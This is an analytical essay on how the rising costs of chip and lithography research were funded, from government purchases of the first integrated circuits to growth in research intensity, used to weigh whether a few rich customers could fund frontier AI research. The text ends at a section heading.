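# Who Paid for Rising Chip and Lithography Research Costs, and What It Implies for Funding Frontier AI

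## Why ask who paid for chip research when the subject is AI?

Computer chips have improved for more than sixty years because chipmakers kept finding ways to fit smaller components onto silicon. Each step took research, which became more expensive as the components shrank. Some of the most expensive steps had very few paying customers. American missile and Moon programmes were the main early buyers of integrated circuits. Three chipmakers bought shares in the Dutch company ASML while it was still developing the printing machines that today's best chips depend on. A handful of firms now place a large share of the orders at the most advanced chip factories.

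Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), face rising research costs, as the chip industry has. Much of the money goes to compute, the computing capacity they need to develop models and serve them to customers. People disagree about how many customers it takes to cover such costs. In the chip industry, we can check which buyers and governments provided the money suppliers needed and which held back.

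### The dispute

One argument is that slow adoption of AI delays research as well as the benefits. Each generation of models costs more to train than the last, so a lab needs revenue that keeps growing, and revenue on that scale has to come from use across the whole economy. But firms take up new technology slowly because they have to reorganise their work around it, so the money for the next model arrives late.

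A lab does not need the whole economy to fund its research. A drug company or a trading firm might gain so much from the best available model that it would pay many thousands of times what an ordinary subscriber pays. Perhaps a hundred such customers could keep the research going even if most offices kept working as before.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025) makes an influential case for slow adoption, but its mechanism differs from that of the first argument. It distinguishes invention (new methods, such as large language models), innovation (the products that developers build on those methods), and diffusion (the spread of use through firms and institutions). Innovation and diffusion feed each other. People use a product, its developers learn where it fails, and the next version can take on harder work. This loop is slow where mistakes have serious consequences, and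 self-driving cars needed more than two decades of it. The pace of learning is the limit here, and revenue plays no part.

Narayanan summarized the point in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*: "Adoption puts a speed limit on innovation." Innovation here means developing products, so the line is not a claim about research budgets. For the invention stage, the slides list another limit, herding, which is researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas. The essay does mention "computational and cost limits" on new methods, but that passage does not trace them to weak sales. Kapoor and Narayanan also hold that their case for slow economic impact would stand even if researchers could speed up progress in methods at will. The claim that slow adoption leads to underfunded research is therefore an inference from their work and needs its own support.

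Some of that support comes from their later writing. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, on the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they describe AI companies as reluctantly coming to accept that success may lie in building products and fostering adoption. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack* (2026), go further. (Akash Kapur is no relation of Sayash Kapoor.) They describe an "upgrade treadmill" on which labs put their revenues into training "and then some". The last three words matter, since they mean that investors cover part of the bill. The constraint on a lab is roughly this:

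research spending ≤ revenue − other costs + outside finance

This is the funding condition. A lab with patient investors can meet it for years, even with too few customers. But investors expect revenue later, so outside finance mostly delays the need for that revenue.

The inference also has a weakness, because slow benefits need not mean slow sales. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves cite the economic historian Paul David on electrification. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, electric dynamos were widespread but did not show up in the productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods before electricity paid off. Suppliers were selling dynamos throughout that period. A supplier can, at least for a time, collect money from customers who have not yet worked out how to profit from what they bought.

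The AI researcher Nathan Lambert comes close to making this reply. Narayanan and Kapur report his view that the market may split in two, with customers at the frontier of knowledge work paying large premiums for products based on the best models and everyone else making do with open ones. The claim that a hundred such customers would be enough is an extrapolation from this prediction, which doesn't specify how many there are. The frontier of knowledge work could easily include tens of thousands of firms.

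The policy writer Dean W. Ball rejects something very like that extrapolation. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog in June, Ball argues that current data centre construction assumes a roughly global market, and that nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve a hundred companies with government permission to use frontier models. He is criticising government restrictions on access, and he describes the plan that investors agreed to fund. A smaller research programme with fewer customers might still be viable, but it would be a different plan.

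### Research as a fixed cost

Research is a fixed cost: the sum is the same whether the supplier goes on to sell one unit or a million. Suppose a research programme costs *F*, the supplier sells *N* units, and each sale leaves a margin *m* over the cost of making that unit. The programme pays for itself when

*N* × *m* ≥ *F*

A $10 billion programme breaks even on 100 million sales with a margin of $100 each, or on 100 sales with a margin of $100 million each. One side of the dispute is relying on the number of sales (*N*) and the other on the margin per sale (*m*).

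Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* emphasizes *N*, arguing that upfront development costs are so enormous that firms will struggle even to break even if they cannot deploy AI widely enough to spread them. A few rich buyers might be enough to cover a one-off cost, but rising costs are harder for them to sustain. If *F* doubles with each generation and *N* stays at 100, every customer has to pay twice as much each time, and eventually the price exceeds what the model is worth to them. Firms also have limited time to recover the cost. Ball points out that a model soon falls behind the frontier, competitors appear and margins shrink, so only sales made before then contribute much.

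High willingness to pay does not guarantee a high *m* either, because competition can push the price below the most that customers would pay. Narayanan and Kapur invoke the Bertrand paradox, in which firms selling identical goods undercut one another until the price equals the cost of producing one more unit. They think the sale of raw model output fits the paradox's assumptions unusually well, because the leading models are similar and customers can easily switch between them. The forum post *Unit economics vs the singularity* adds distillation, the training of a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. If distilled copies come close to the original, a lab can keep its customers only by constantly improving its models, which means spending *F* again. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expects a shortage of compute to keep the labs' margins high, but Narayanan and Kapur regard the shortage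 as temporary.

They also calculate how much revenue the industry would need if margins were thin. Investors may put $4 trillion to $8 trillion into AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. To recover that over five years at a net margin of 5 percent, the industry would need revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year, and the upper figure is about a quarter of world output. No small group of customers could pay that. But the result depends heavily on the margin. At 50 percent, the industry would need $1.6 trillion to $3.2 trillion a year, or at least $16 billion from each of a hundred customers. Part of the investment also builds capacity for a mass market, which a lab with a hundred customers would not need, so these figures overstate the cost of research alone.

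Narayanan and Kapur compare AI with six capital-heavy industries. Chip manufacturing is one of two that partly escaped the squeeze on margins. They attribute this to the near-monopoly of the Taiwanese company TSMC in the most advanced chips. They study who keeps the profits, which is a separate question from who paid for the research. Answering the second question requires knowing who sells what to whom.

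### From the lithography machine to the phone

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries an electronic circuit. The most advanced chips contain tens of billions of transistors, which are tiny switches. Chipmakers produce many chips at a time on a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, in a factory called a fab. In lithography, a machine prints the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light, and this step limits how small the features can be more than any other. The newest kind, EUV lithography, uses extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML sells the machines. The leading edge is the most advanced process in volume production at a given time.

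Some companies, Intel for one, design chips and also make them. A foundry, such as TSMC, makes chips that other companies have designed. In outline the chain of sales looks like this:

| Seller | Product | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Toolmaker (ASML) | Lithography machines | Chipmakers, including foundries |
| Foundry (TSMC) | Chips made to a customer's design | Chip designers |
| Chip designer (Nvidia, Qualcomm) | Chips under its own name | Makers of phones, computers and servers |
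| Device maker (Dell, Xiaomi) | Finished devices | End users |

A company can fit in more than one row. Apple, for example, designs the processor for its phones and also sells the phones. A frontier lab is near the bottom, where it buys or rents servers, and it starts a further chain by selling access to its models.

Money moves up the table from the end user to the toolmaker, and the number of payers can change greatly from row to row. A direct buyer is the organisation that pays the supplier, whoever ends up using the product. Final demand is the end users' spending, which ultimately pays for the component or tool. TSMC makes the main processor in an iPhone and has one direct buyer for it, Apple. The final demand comes from the well over a hundred million people who buy an iPhone each year, and if they stopped, Apple's orders would soon stop too. The chain for a guided missile is shorter.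 A contractor buys the chips and a military service buys the missile, so the direct buyers are few and the final demand is narrow.

A supplier's accounts show only its direct buyers. Buyer concentration means that a few of these buyers provide a large share of the supplier's revenue. A toolmaker that gets most of its revenue from three customers has concentrated buyers, whether the money ultimately comes from those three organisations or from three billion people. Similarly, an AI lab that sells mainly to ten software companies still depends on wide adoption to fund its research if those companies resell the model inside products with millions of users. A chip case therefore supports the idea that a few rich customers are enough only if its final demand is narrow.

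### How a buyer can pay for a supplier's research

Buyers and governments have five main channels for this:

- Profit margin on ordinary purchases: the buyer pays more than the product cost to make, and the supplier spends some of the difference on research.
- Research contracts: the buyer or a government pays the supplier to carry out a particular piece of research.
- Equity: the buyer or a government acquires new shares in the supplier, which gets cash that it need not repay.
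- Prepayments and advance orders: the buyer pays early or commits itself to buy, and the supplier invests or borrows on the strength of it.
- Subsidies: a government gives grants or tax relief without taking products or shares in return.

These ways of funding research differ in who carries the risk. A supplier that relies on its profit margin pays for the next generation of a product out of sales of the current one, which already works. With a research contract or a share purchase, the payer provides the money first and loses some or all of it if the research fails. An advance order falls between the two, because the buyer often owes nothing until the supplier delivers.

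Who should pay for frontier AI is still an open question. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes full government ownership, and it appeared when observers were asking whether the leading labs would ever be sustainably profitable. Who pays probably also affects what the labs build. *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, expects commercial incentives to significantly affect how AI capabilities develop and spread, since private companies lead the research. A lab funded by the state would have different incentives.

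### What a few past cases can show

A reference class is a set of past cases used to judge how likely an outcome is in a new case. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of insurers using past car accidents to price policies. They deny that any useful reference class exists for catastrophic risks from advanced AI. But funding research is more ordinary than a catastrophe, and chip suppliers offer several cases of rising fixed costs and few buyers.

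A handful of chip cases is too few to yield a probability that anyone should trust. But one supplier whose costs kept rising for years, and whose narrow final demand kept covering them, would be enough to show that such funding is possible. The cases can also show which channel carried the money and what the buyers wanted in exchange. Successes such as EUV lithography come to mind first because they are famous for having worked, so a fair reference class also has to include the projects that large customers backed for a while and then dropped.

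## How fast have chip research costs risen, and what kept them affordable?

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components that gave a chip the lowest cost per component was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years, according to the engineering site EmbeddedRelated. Chipmakers planned around this forecast, known as Moore's law, and customers came to expect steady gains in performance per watt and per dollar, on schedule (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026). To keep those customers, chipmakers had to pay for the next doubling, whatever it cost.

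### Counting the researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known estimate of how chip research costs rose. The economists found that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They calculated the number of researchers by dividing firms' annual spending on semiconductor research by researchers' wages. The result, which they call the effective number of researchers, is how many people the firms could have hired if they had spent the whole budget on pay. Dividing by wages adjusts for inflation and rising salaries, so the figure measures research effort rather than dollars.

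They then treat progress as a product of two things:

growth rate of transistors per chip = effective researchers × research productivity

The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, which is growth of about 35 percent a year, compounded continuously. Because that growth rate held steady while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, research productivity, or growth per researcher, must have fallen to an eighteenth of its old level. Over those 43 years, the number of researchers rose by about 7 percent a year and productivity fell by about 6.5 percent a year, halving roughly every ten years.

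Spending in dollars rose even faster because wages also rose. If researchers' pay grew by 4 percent a year (a round number for illustration), spending grew by about 11 percent a year and reached nearly a hundred times its starting level.

### How far to trust the 18-fold figure

Whether research productivity fell depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant percentage growth. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, tried the alternative, in which each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. Chips were gaining transistors more than a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, so on this definition research productivity rose about 64,000-fold. Transistor counts alone can't settle which definition is better. The choice doesn't matter for the question of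 who paid, because customers wanted a doubling every two years, and the measured effort behind each doubling rose 18-fold on either definition.

The 18-fold figure is less reliable. It includes all the research done by the main firms, much of which had little to do with making chips denser. Only about a tenth of Intel's patents in the 2010s were in semiconductors. Bloom and colleagues' narrower estimate, which allows for this, is an 8-fold rise, or about 5 percent a year.

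Guzey and colleagues then made further adjustments based on assumptions instead of data, as a hypothetical exercise. If half the remaining work went into other semiconductor products, such as solar cells and sensors, the number of researchers needed rose only 4-fold. If the best engineers also left for software, making the average researcher a quarter as productive, the number did not rise at all. Also allowing for firms becoming old and bureaucratic would make chip ideas easier to find than in 1971. But they say they find it implausible that the number of researchers needed stayed constant.

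The step about talent is the most contested. Bloom and colleagues argue that their measure already accounts for talent, because less able researchers earn less and so add less to spending. Guzey and colleagues reply that pay is only weakly related to ability. For example, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak earned $25,000 a year as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, when the average man with a four-year degree earned about $20,500.

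In a reply printed with the critique, Bloom and colleagues doubt that as few equally able researchers were advancing Moore's law in 2005 as in 1975. Clancy writes in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* that for productivity to have held steady, the share of chip research aimed at density would have had to fall from 100 percent in 1970 to about 5 percent in 2015. He accepts that researchers have other goals, but not that the shift was nearly that large. This seems right, and it leaves 8-fold to 18-fold as a reasonable range for the rise in research effort.

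The reason for the rise is less certain. Bloom and colleagues assume that more research effort brings faster progress. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) objects that nothing in their paper or dataset supports this assumption, and that readers who reject it may also reject the conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find. The objection mainly concerns their estimate for the whole economy but also applies to their other cases. Rival chipmakers may have largely duplicated one another's work, in which case spending could have risen without the research getting any harder. *Below the Surface* (2026) names two further causes, physical limits and growing unit costs, and treats them as hard to separate.

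### The price of a fab

Chipmakers also had to build factories. Moore credited a second law to Arthur Rock, an Intel board member. Rock's law is that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, according to the blog Conversable Economist (2025).

Around 1970 a fab cost about $4 million, or $31 million in 2024 dollars, according to an article by Brian Potter on SemiWiki. By 2024 a modern fab could cost $10 billion to $20 billion or more. Intel was building two in Arizona at a projected $15 billion each, and Samsung expected to spend $25 billion on its fab in Taylor, Texas. In January 2026, the International Center for Law & Economics gave the same range for leading-edge fabs and put the cost of a single EUV lithography machine of the newest kind at more than $400 million.

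Rock's law slightly overstates the rise. Doubling every four years from $4 million in 1970 would give about $46 billion in 2024. A price of $10 billion to $20 billion implies doubling roughly every four and a half years, or about 16 percent growth a year. After inflation, the doubling time is closer to six years.

Chipmakers pay for fabs and research out of the same sales. In the funding condition, the cost of fabs is one of the "other costs" subtracted from revenue before any is left for research. American chip companies spent $70.0 billion on research and $49.5 billion on plant and equipment in 2024, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *2025 SIA Factbook* (2025). Together that was about 38 percent of their sales, even though the total includes companies that design chips and own no fabs. TSMC, which builds its own fabs, typically spends 30 to 50 percent of its revenue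 on capital investment alone.

### Research spending beside revenue

Research intensity is research and development spending divided by revenue, so if it stays level while research spending rises, revenue is rising at the same rate. The market research firm IC Insights published this ratio for chip companies worldwide. Its figures appeared in Design & Reuse's *Semiconductor R&D Spending Rises 7% Despite Weak Market* (2013), the same site's *Semiconductor R&D Growth Slows in 2015*, EDACafe (2020) and I-Connect007's *Semiconductor R&D Spending to Rise 9% After Hitting Record in 2021*.

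| Period | Research intensity of chip companies worldwide |
|---|---|
| Late 1970s and early 1980s | 7–8% |
| Early 1990s | 10–12% |
| 2008 and 2009 | 17.5% |
| 2012 | 16.7% ($53.0 billion on sales of $317.6 billion) |
| 2015 | 16.0% ($56.4 billion on sales of $353.6 billion) |
| 2018 | 13.0% |
| 2019 | 15.1% |
| 2021 | 13.1% |

Research intensity more than doubled between about 1980 and 2008 and has fallen slightly since then. The long-run average that EDACafe reports, 14.6 percent for 1978 to 2019, does not show the earlier rise.

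Research spending as a share of sales changes from year to year mostly because sales change. The share dropped in 2017 and 2018 because revenue from memory chips was booming. It jumped in 2019 because memory revenue fell by a third and the whole market by 12 percent, while companies cut research spending by only 1 percent.

US chip companies spend a larger share of their sales on research, and that share has changed less. Their sales grew from $71.1 billion in 2001 to $318.2 billion in 2024, or 6.7 percent a year, while their research spending grew by about 7.5 percent a year. These figures imply that research took about 19 percent of sales in 2001 and 22 percent in 2024. At those growth rates, the share would take more than ninety years to double. LaRocca (2026), in *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition*, reports that it fell to 18 percent in 2025, with research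 spending of $76.8 billion on sales of $425 billion.

These ratios also allow a rough estimate of how much of the rise in research effort was paid for by market growth. Worldwide research intensity rose from about 7.5 percent in the late 1970s to 15.8 percent in 2014, a factor of 2.1. If it was also about 7.5 percent in 1971, an 18-fold rise in effort implies that sales, measured in researchers' wages, grew by a factor of about 8.5. On the narrower 8-fold estimate, sales grew by a factor of 3.8. The split is only approximate because the two datasets cover different sets of firms, but market growth contributed much more than rising intensity under both estimates.

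Companies varied widely around this average. Research spending grew faster than sales at Intel, whose processors were then at the leading edge, rising from 9.3 percent of sales in 1995 to 24.0 percent in 2015. In 2012 Intel spent $10.1 billion on research, more than a third of the combined total for the ten biggest spenders. At Samsung, which mainly sold memory chips, the share fell from 25 percent in 2001 to 8 percent in 2010, as chip sales grew by 16 percent a year and research spending by only 5 percent.

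### More buyers, or more from each buyer?

If the ratio of research spending to revenue is stable, revenue has kept up with research spending. Revenue could have grown because there were more buyers or because the same buyers paid more. In the second case, the burden on buyers would have grown even though the ratio didn't change.

For most of the industry's history, the growth seems to have come from more people buying more things with chips in them. In 2024, computers accounted for 34.9 percent of chip demand, communications (including phones) for 33.0 percent, and government (including the military) for 1.0 percent. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which lobbies for the industry, attributes the vast majority of demand to products that consumers ultimately buy. Its computer category presumably includes servers that only businesses buy, but final demand is still spread far more widely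 than it would be among a hundred rich customers.

Falling prices kept bringing in new buyers. The chip analyst G. Dan Hutcheson stresses that Moore was thinking about supply and demand as well as shrinking components, and expected lower prices to create new demand. Cheaper transistors made it worthwhile to put chips into products that had never had them. Buyers of those products helped pay for the next round of research, so nobody had to pay more for the same thing.

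Hutcheson (2025), in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, argues that shrinking transistors no longer makes each one cheaper, because the cost of a given area of finished wafer is now rising faster than the number of transistors that fit on it. If he is right, chipmakers have to recover the cost of each new generation from buyers who will pay extra for better performance.

The industry's statistics body, WSTS, expects chip sales to rise from $795.6 billion in 2025 to $1.80 trillion in 2026 and $2.60 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026). Chen (2026), in *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter*, reports sales of $517.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026, about four fifths of the total for all of 2024. Unless chipmakers more than double their research budgets within a year, research spending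 will fall steeply as a share of sales.

But much of that money comes from higher prices. In April the market research firm Gartner (2026) estimated that prices of DRAM and NAND flash, the two main types of memory chip, would rise by 125 percent and 234 percent respectively in 2026. In August, Gartner (2026) forecast that revenue from everything except memory would grow much more slowly, from $589 billion in 2025 to about $718 billion in 2026. It also forecast that AI data centres would account for 36.5 percent of chip revenue in 2026 and more than 53 percent by 2030.

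So sellers can charge far more at short notice for something scarce that buyers badly want. This weakly supports the idea that a few determined customers could fund a lot of research. The support is weak because Gartner expects the surge in memory prices to pass, with meaningful relief from late 2027, and a chipmaker can't plan a decade of research around a shortage.

### How long could a fixed group of buyers keep paying?

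In symbols, the funding condition is

*C* ≤ *mR* + *F*

*C* is research spending, *R* is revenue, *m* is the share of revenue left after other costs, and *F* is outside finance. (In the break-even formula, *m* was a sum in dollars per unit and *F* was the cost of the research programme.)

Without outside finance, this reduces to *C*/*R* ≤ *m*, so research intensity can't exceed the share of revenue left after other costs. The chip industry was well below this limit in 1980 and has since moved closer to it. Research intensity can't keep rising indefinitely, because four doublings from 8 percent would take research past 100 percent of sales.

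Suppose *N* buyers each spend *s*, so *R* = *Ns*. The chip industry could raise *N*. If *N* and *m* are fixed and there is no outside investment, *s* has to grow as fast as *C*, but it can't exceed what the product is worth to each buyer.

Take a supplier with a hundred buyers and a research bill of $10 billion a year, so that each buyer contributes $100 million. Suppose the product is valuable enough that each could contribute at most $1 billion. Together they can cover ten times today's research cost. If costs grow at a yearly rate *g* and the buyers can cover *k* times today's cost, they reach their limit after

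*T* = ln *k* / ln(1 + *g*)

years. With *k* = 10, costs growing by 10 percent a year get there in about 24 years, and costs that double every year get there in about 3.3 years.

| Growth in research costs | Years until costs are 10 times today's | Years until costs are 100 times today's |
|---|---|---|
| 7% a year (chip research effort, 1971–2014) | 34 | 68 |
| 10% a year | 24 | 48 |
| Doubling every four years (Rock's law) | 13 | 27 |
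| Doubling every year | 3.3 | 6.6 |

How long rising costs stay affordable depends much more on how fast they grow than on how wealthy the buyers are. Customers who can pay ten times as much can cover another 24 years of growth at 10 percent a year, but only a little over three years if costs double annually.

Outside finance also helps much more when costs grow slowly. At 10 percent growth, the research bill reaches about $108 billion in year 25, and investors need to cover only the $8 billion that buyers can't. If costs double every year, investors would have to cover $60 billion in year 4 and $220 billion in year 5.

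The weak point of the example is the fixed ceiling. Research is supposed to make the product better, and a better product is usually worth more. If the most that buyers will pay grows at a yearly rate *h*, the formula becomes

*T* = ln *k* / ln((1 + *g*)/(1 + *h*))

If costs grow by 10 percent a year and value by 7 percent, the limit is 83 years away, too far off to matter in practice. If costs double every year and value grows by 50 percent, the limit is 8 years away. As long as value keeps pace with cost, there is no limit, and a hundred buyers can keep paying. But after ten years of doubling, research would cost about $10 trillion a year, and each buyer would have to get more than $100 billion a year of value from the product.

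## Did missile and Moon programmes pay for the first integrated circuits?

Even fewer customers paid for the first integrated circuits than the hundred buyers in that example. American firms sold about $4 million worth in 1962, and the US government paid for nearly all of it, either directly or through the contractors that built its missiles and spacecraft. Few customers bought the chips or the products that contained them, so this case could support the idea that a few rich customers are enough.

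An integrated circuit is a chip that holds several components and the connections between them. Before it existed, engineers bought separate transistors and other parts and soldered them together. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built a working integrated circuit by hand in 1958. The next year Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor, a young Californian company, worked out how to make them in batches.

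### Why missile builders accepted the price

Early integrated circuits were a bad buy for most customers. They were slow and replaced only a few parts. They often cost as much as 50 times more than those parts, according to the historian Leslie Berlin, as summarized in NASA's *Historical Studies in the Societal Impact of Spaceflight* (2016). Many circuit designers also feared that the chips would put them out of work.

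In 1962 the US Air Force wanted its Minuteman nuclear missile to fly further without giving up payload or reliability. *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, an Air Force Systems Command account from about 1965, explains that a new propulsion system would have been slow and costly to develop, so the contractor, Autonetics, proposed shrinking the guidance electronics instead. The new model, Minuteman II, used about 3,000 integrated circuits, which came to about $93,000 per missile at the 1963 average price of $31 each. Spacecraft designers were also short of electric power, because batteries and fuel cells add weight.

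The Air Force cared even more about reliability. After the Second World War, complex airborne equipment sometimes ran for only minutes between failures, and each generation of aircraft carried more of it. If a machine has *n* connections and each works with probability *p*, all of them work with probability *pⁿ*. A machine with 10,000 soldered joints that are each 99.99 percent reliable has a 37 percent chance of working, compared with 90 percent for a machine with 1,000 joints.

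Integrated circuits removed most of the joints. In 1961 Texas Instruments built a demonstration computer for the Air Force that used 587 integrated circuits in place of 8,500 separate components, according to *1962*, an entry in the Computer History Museum's timeline of chip history. By mid-1964 the circuits in Apollo guidance computers had run for a combined 19 million hours with two failures, one of them caused by moving the computer.

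### From $1,000 to $11.25

The Instrumentation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed the guidance computer for the Apollo spacecraft, but the laboratory first ordered integrated circuits for the computer in the US Navy's Polaris missile. EEJournal's *The First ICs on the Moon* (2024) reports that the Navy authorized the order in 1959, two years before MIT had an Apollo contract. Texas Instruments made the circuits by hand and delivered them only in late 1962. By then Fairchild was selling comparable circuits for about a ninetieth of the price.

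| Date | Order | Price per circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 64 from Texas Instruments | $1,000 |
| February 1962 | 100 from Fairchild | $43.50 |
| April 1962 | 200 from Fairchild | $29.10 |
| October 1962 | 1,000 or more from Fairchild | $11.25 |
| April 1963 | 3,000 | $15.00 |

MIT's orders in early 1962 were too small to have caused this drop in price. Fairchild had introduced its circuits at $120 each in March 1961 and was making hundreds a week by that summer. Texas Instruments cut its price from $435 to $76 within 90 days and still found few buyers. Both companies were cutting prices to attract customers well before any large order.

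In November 1962 Eldon Hall, who led the design of the Apollo computer's hardware, proposed that NASA switch to integrated circuits, and NASA agreed the next month. Hall recalls in *Integrated Circuits in the Apollo Guidance Computer* that opposition arose quickly. An engineer at Raytheon, which was to manufacture the computer, calculated that Fairchild's circuits would not work under worst-case conditions, and statisticians predicted too many breakdowns. The doubts faded only after computers had run for long periods without failing.

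Hall used a single type of logic circuit throughout, about 4,100 in each early machine, so that suppliers would make one part in large numbers and learn to make it well. MIT struggled to find second suppliers, and cancelled one order with Texas Instruments in November 1963 after the company failed to deliver. *Strict control kept out semiconductor flaws* (Speer, 1969) reported that Fairchild needed separate production lines for Apollo parts, and that Raytheon sent back whole lots of transistors if too many failed inspection.

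Texas Instruments won a contract in the autumn of 1962 to develop custom circuits for Minuteman II. The Computer History Museum gives the number of circuits as 13 in one place and 22 in another. The NASA history values the contracts at $1.2 million for Texas Instruments and $300,000 each for Westinghouse and RCA. By 1965 factories were making six or seven missiles a week. The same history gives the supply of circuits as more than 4,000 a week, which looks too low, since six missiles with 3,000 circuits each would need 18,000.

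### The government's share

The usual figures for who bought integrated circuits come from the economist John Tilton, who published them in 1971. Richard Levin reprinted them in 1982, and Slomovic (1988) took them from Levin for *Anteing Up*. The average prices below are Electronic Industries Association figures, taken from *Economic Impact of Large Public Programs* (Ginzberg and colleagues, 1976). The last column gives the approximate number of circuits, calculated by dividing sales by the average price.

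| Year | US sales ($ million) | Government purchases ($ million) | Government share | Average price | Circuits sold (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | $50.00 | 0.08 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | $31.00 | 0.5 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | $18.50 | 2.2 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | $8.33 | 9.5 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | $5.05 | 29 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | $3.32 | 69 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | $2.33 | 134 |

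Some accounts differ for 1963, including one that a user reposted in the forum thread *Elon Musk's Martian Fantasy*, which gives 85 percent for both 1963 and 1964. Tilton's figures for 1963 are $15 million out of $16 million, or 94 percent, so the 85 percent for that year is probably a copying error.

The shares for 1962 to 1964 are Tilton's estimates and are less reliable than the later ones. Manufacturers often didn't know who would end up with their products. The government column also combines NASA with the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and two other agencies, so it doesn't show the Moon programme separately from the military.

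Apollo and Minuteman II can't account for most of the $54 million the government spent on integrated circuits from 1962 to 1964, though they get most of the credit. NASA had bought about 200,000 circuits for Apollo by late 1964. At $20 each, the conservative price Herbert Kleiman assumed in his 1966 thesis, they would have cost $4 million. Even if Apollo paid twice that price, and the Minuteman contracts grew well beyond their first $1.8 million, other government projects must have supplied a large part of the rest. The government was the one final payer, but it was buying for many programmes that each had their own reasons to want small, reliable electronics.

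The sums were also small. The $54 million equals about $550 million in 2024 dollars, not much more than the price of one of today's most expensive lithography machines.

### Getting cheaper with practice

Chipmakers' costs fall as they gain experience. Many of the first chips off a new production line are faulty, and engineers track down the causes by making more. Ginzberg and colleagues report the industry's rule of thumb that the average cost of a new component falls by 20 to 30 percent each time cumulative output, the total number made so far, doubles. This relationship is the learning curve:

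later cost ÷ earlier cost = (1 − *r*)*ᵈ*

Here *r* is the fall in cost per doubling and *d* is the number of times cumulative output has doubled.

The table gives prices, not costs, but they are close enough for a rough check. Cumulative sales grew from about 42 million circuits at the end of 1966 to 110 million at the end of 1967, a factor of 2.65, or 1.41 doublings. The average price fell from $5.05 to $3.32, which is 66 percent of its earlier level. Solving (1 − *r*)^1.41 = 0.66 gives an *r* of about 26 percent, in the middle of the industry's range. From 1962 to 1968 as a whole, *r* is about 23 percent.

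When production costs fall with experience, early buyers pay for some of the savings that later buyers get. The government bought nearly nine tenths of all integrated circuits by value up to the end of 1964, so chipmakers got most of their early practice from filling its orders. Cumulative output doubled about five times between the end of 1962 and the end of 1964, on total sales of only $57 million in those two years.

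Later doublings of total output were far more expensive because each one required as many new circuits as the industry had made until then. The next six and a half doublings, between 1965 and 1968, took $767 million of sales, and the government paid less than half of that. A narrow group of buyers could afford the start of this learning curve much more easily than the rest.

### Purchases against research contracts

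The government also paid for research directly, but it spent much less that way. Between 1955 and 1961 it gave semiconductor firms about $39 million for research and development and $27 million to improve production lines, mostly for transistors. Over the same years it bought $842 million worth of semiconductors, nearly thirteen times the combined $66 million. That total leaves out research money that reached chip firms through weapons contractors. A Defense Department survey that counted this money found that the department paid for about a quarter of the industry's research in 1958 and 1959.

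Much of the money for miniaturization went to designs that lost out to the integrated circuit. The Army spent $26 million, mainly at RCA, on a system of stacked modules. The Air Force favoured molecular electronics, in which a single block of material would do the work of a whole circuit, with no part corresponding to a particular transistor or resistor. In April 1959 the Air Force gave Westinghouse a contract with about $2 million in emergency funds. A Defense Department advisory group had objected because it thought the plan rested on abstract requirements instead of scientific fact.

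Kilby built his circuit without government money, and it fitted none of the military's programmes. The Air Force backed it anyway, with a $1.15 million contract in June 1959 and another $2.1 million in December 1960 to improve production. Slomovic quotes a 1977 MIT study which concluded that "substantially none" of the major semiconductor innovations came directly from defence-sponsored projects. But she credits the military with recognizing useful inventions quickly and paying to make them practical.

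Fairchild's managers were happy to sell to the military but reluctant to take its research contracts. Air Force Systems Command, which claims much of the credit for integrated circuits, acknowledges that Fairchild developed its first ones without government support. A firm that paid for its own research also kept control of it. Bell Labs told the military about its invention of the transistor only a week before announcing it publicly, because it feared that officials would classify it.

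According to a 1964 industry estimate, an initial government outlay of $2 million led to about $100 million of research and development. That fifty-to-one ratio probably overstates the effect of the public money. The estimate has no dates or breakdown, and the $100 million seems to include later government contracts as well as companies' own spending. The $2 million matches the first Westinghouse contract and leaves out what the government spent on buying circuits.

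If the $100 million figure is even roughly right, profits on integrated circuits can't have paid for the research behind them, because the industry's total sales of the circuits had reached only $61 million by the end of 1964. Most of the money must have come from transistor sales, research contracts and owners who expected orders later. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, argues that the prospect of large military contracts worked rather like a prize, which led Texas Instruments to invest its own funds.

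The high prices the government paid for the first units helped firms justify their investment, and progress payments gave them cash while work was still under way. Purchases also went to different companies than research money did. Established electronics firms got most of the research money, while newer ones, including Texas Instruments and Fairchild, received 22 percent of federal research contracts in 1959 but made 63 percent of the industry's sales. Military buyers were unusually willing to try untested suppliers.

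### From missiles to computers and calculators

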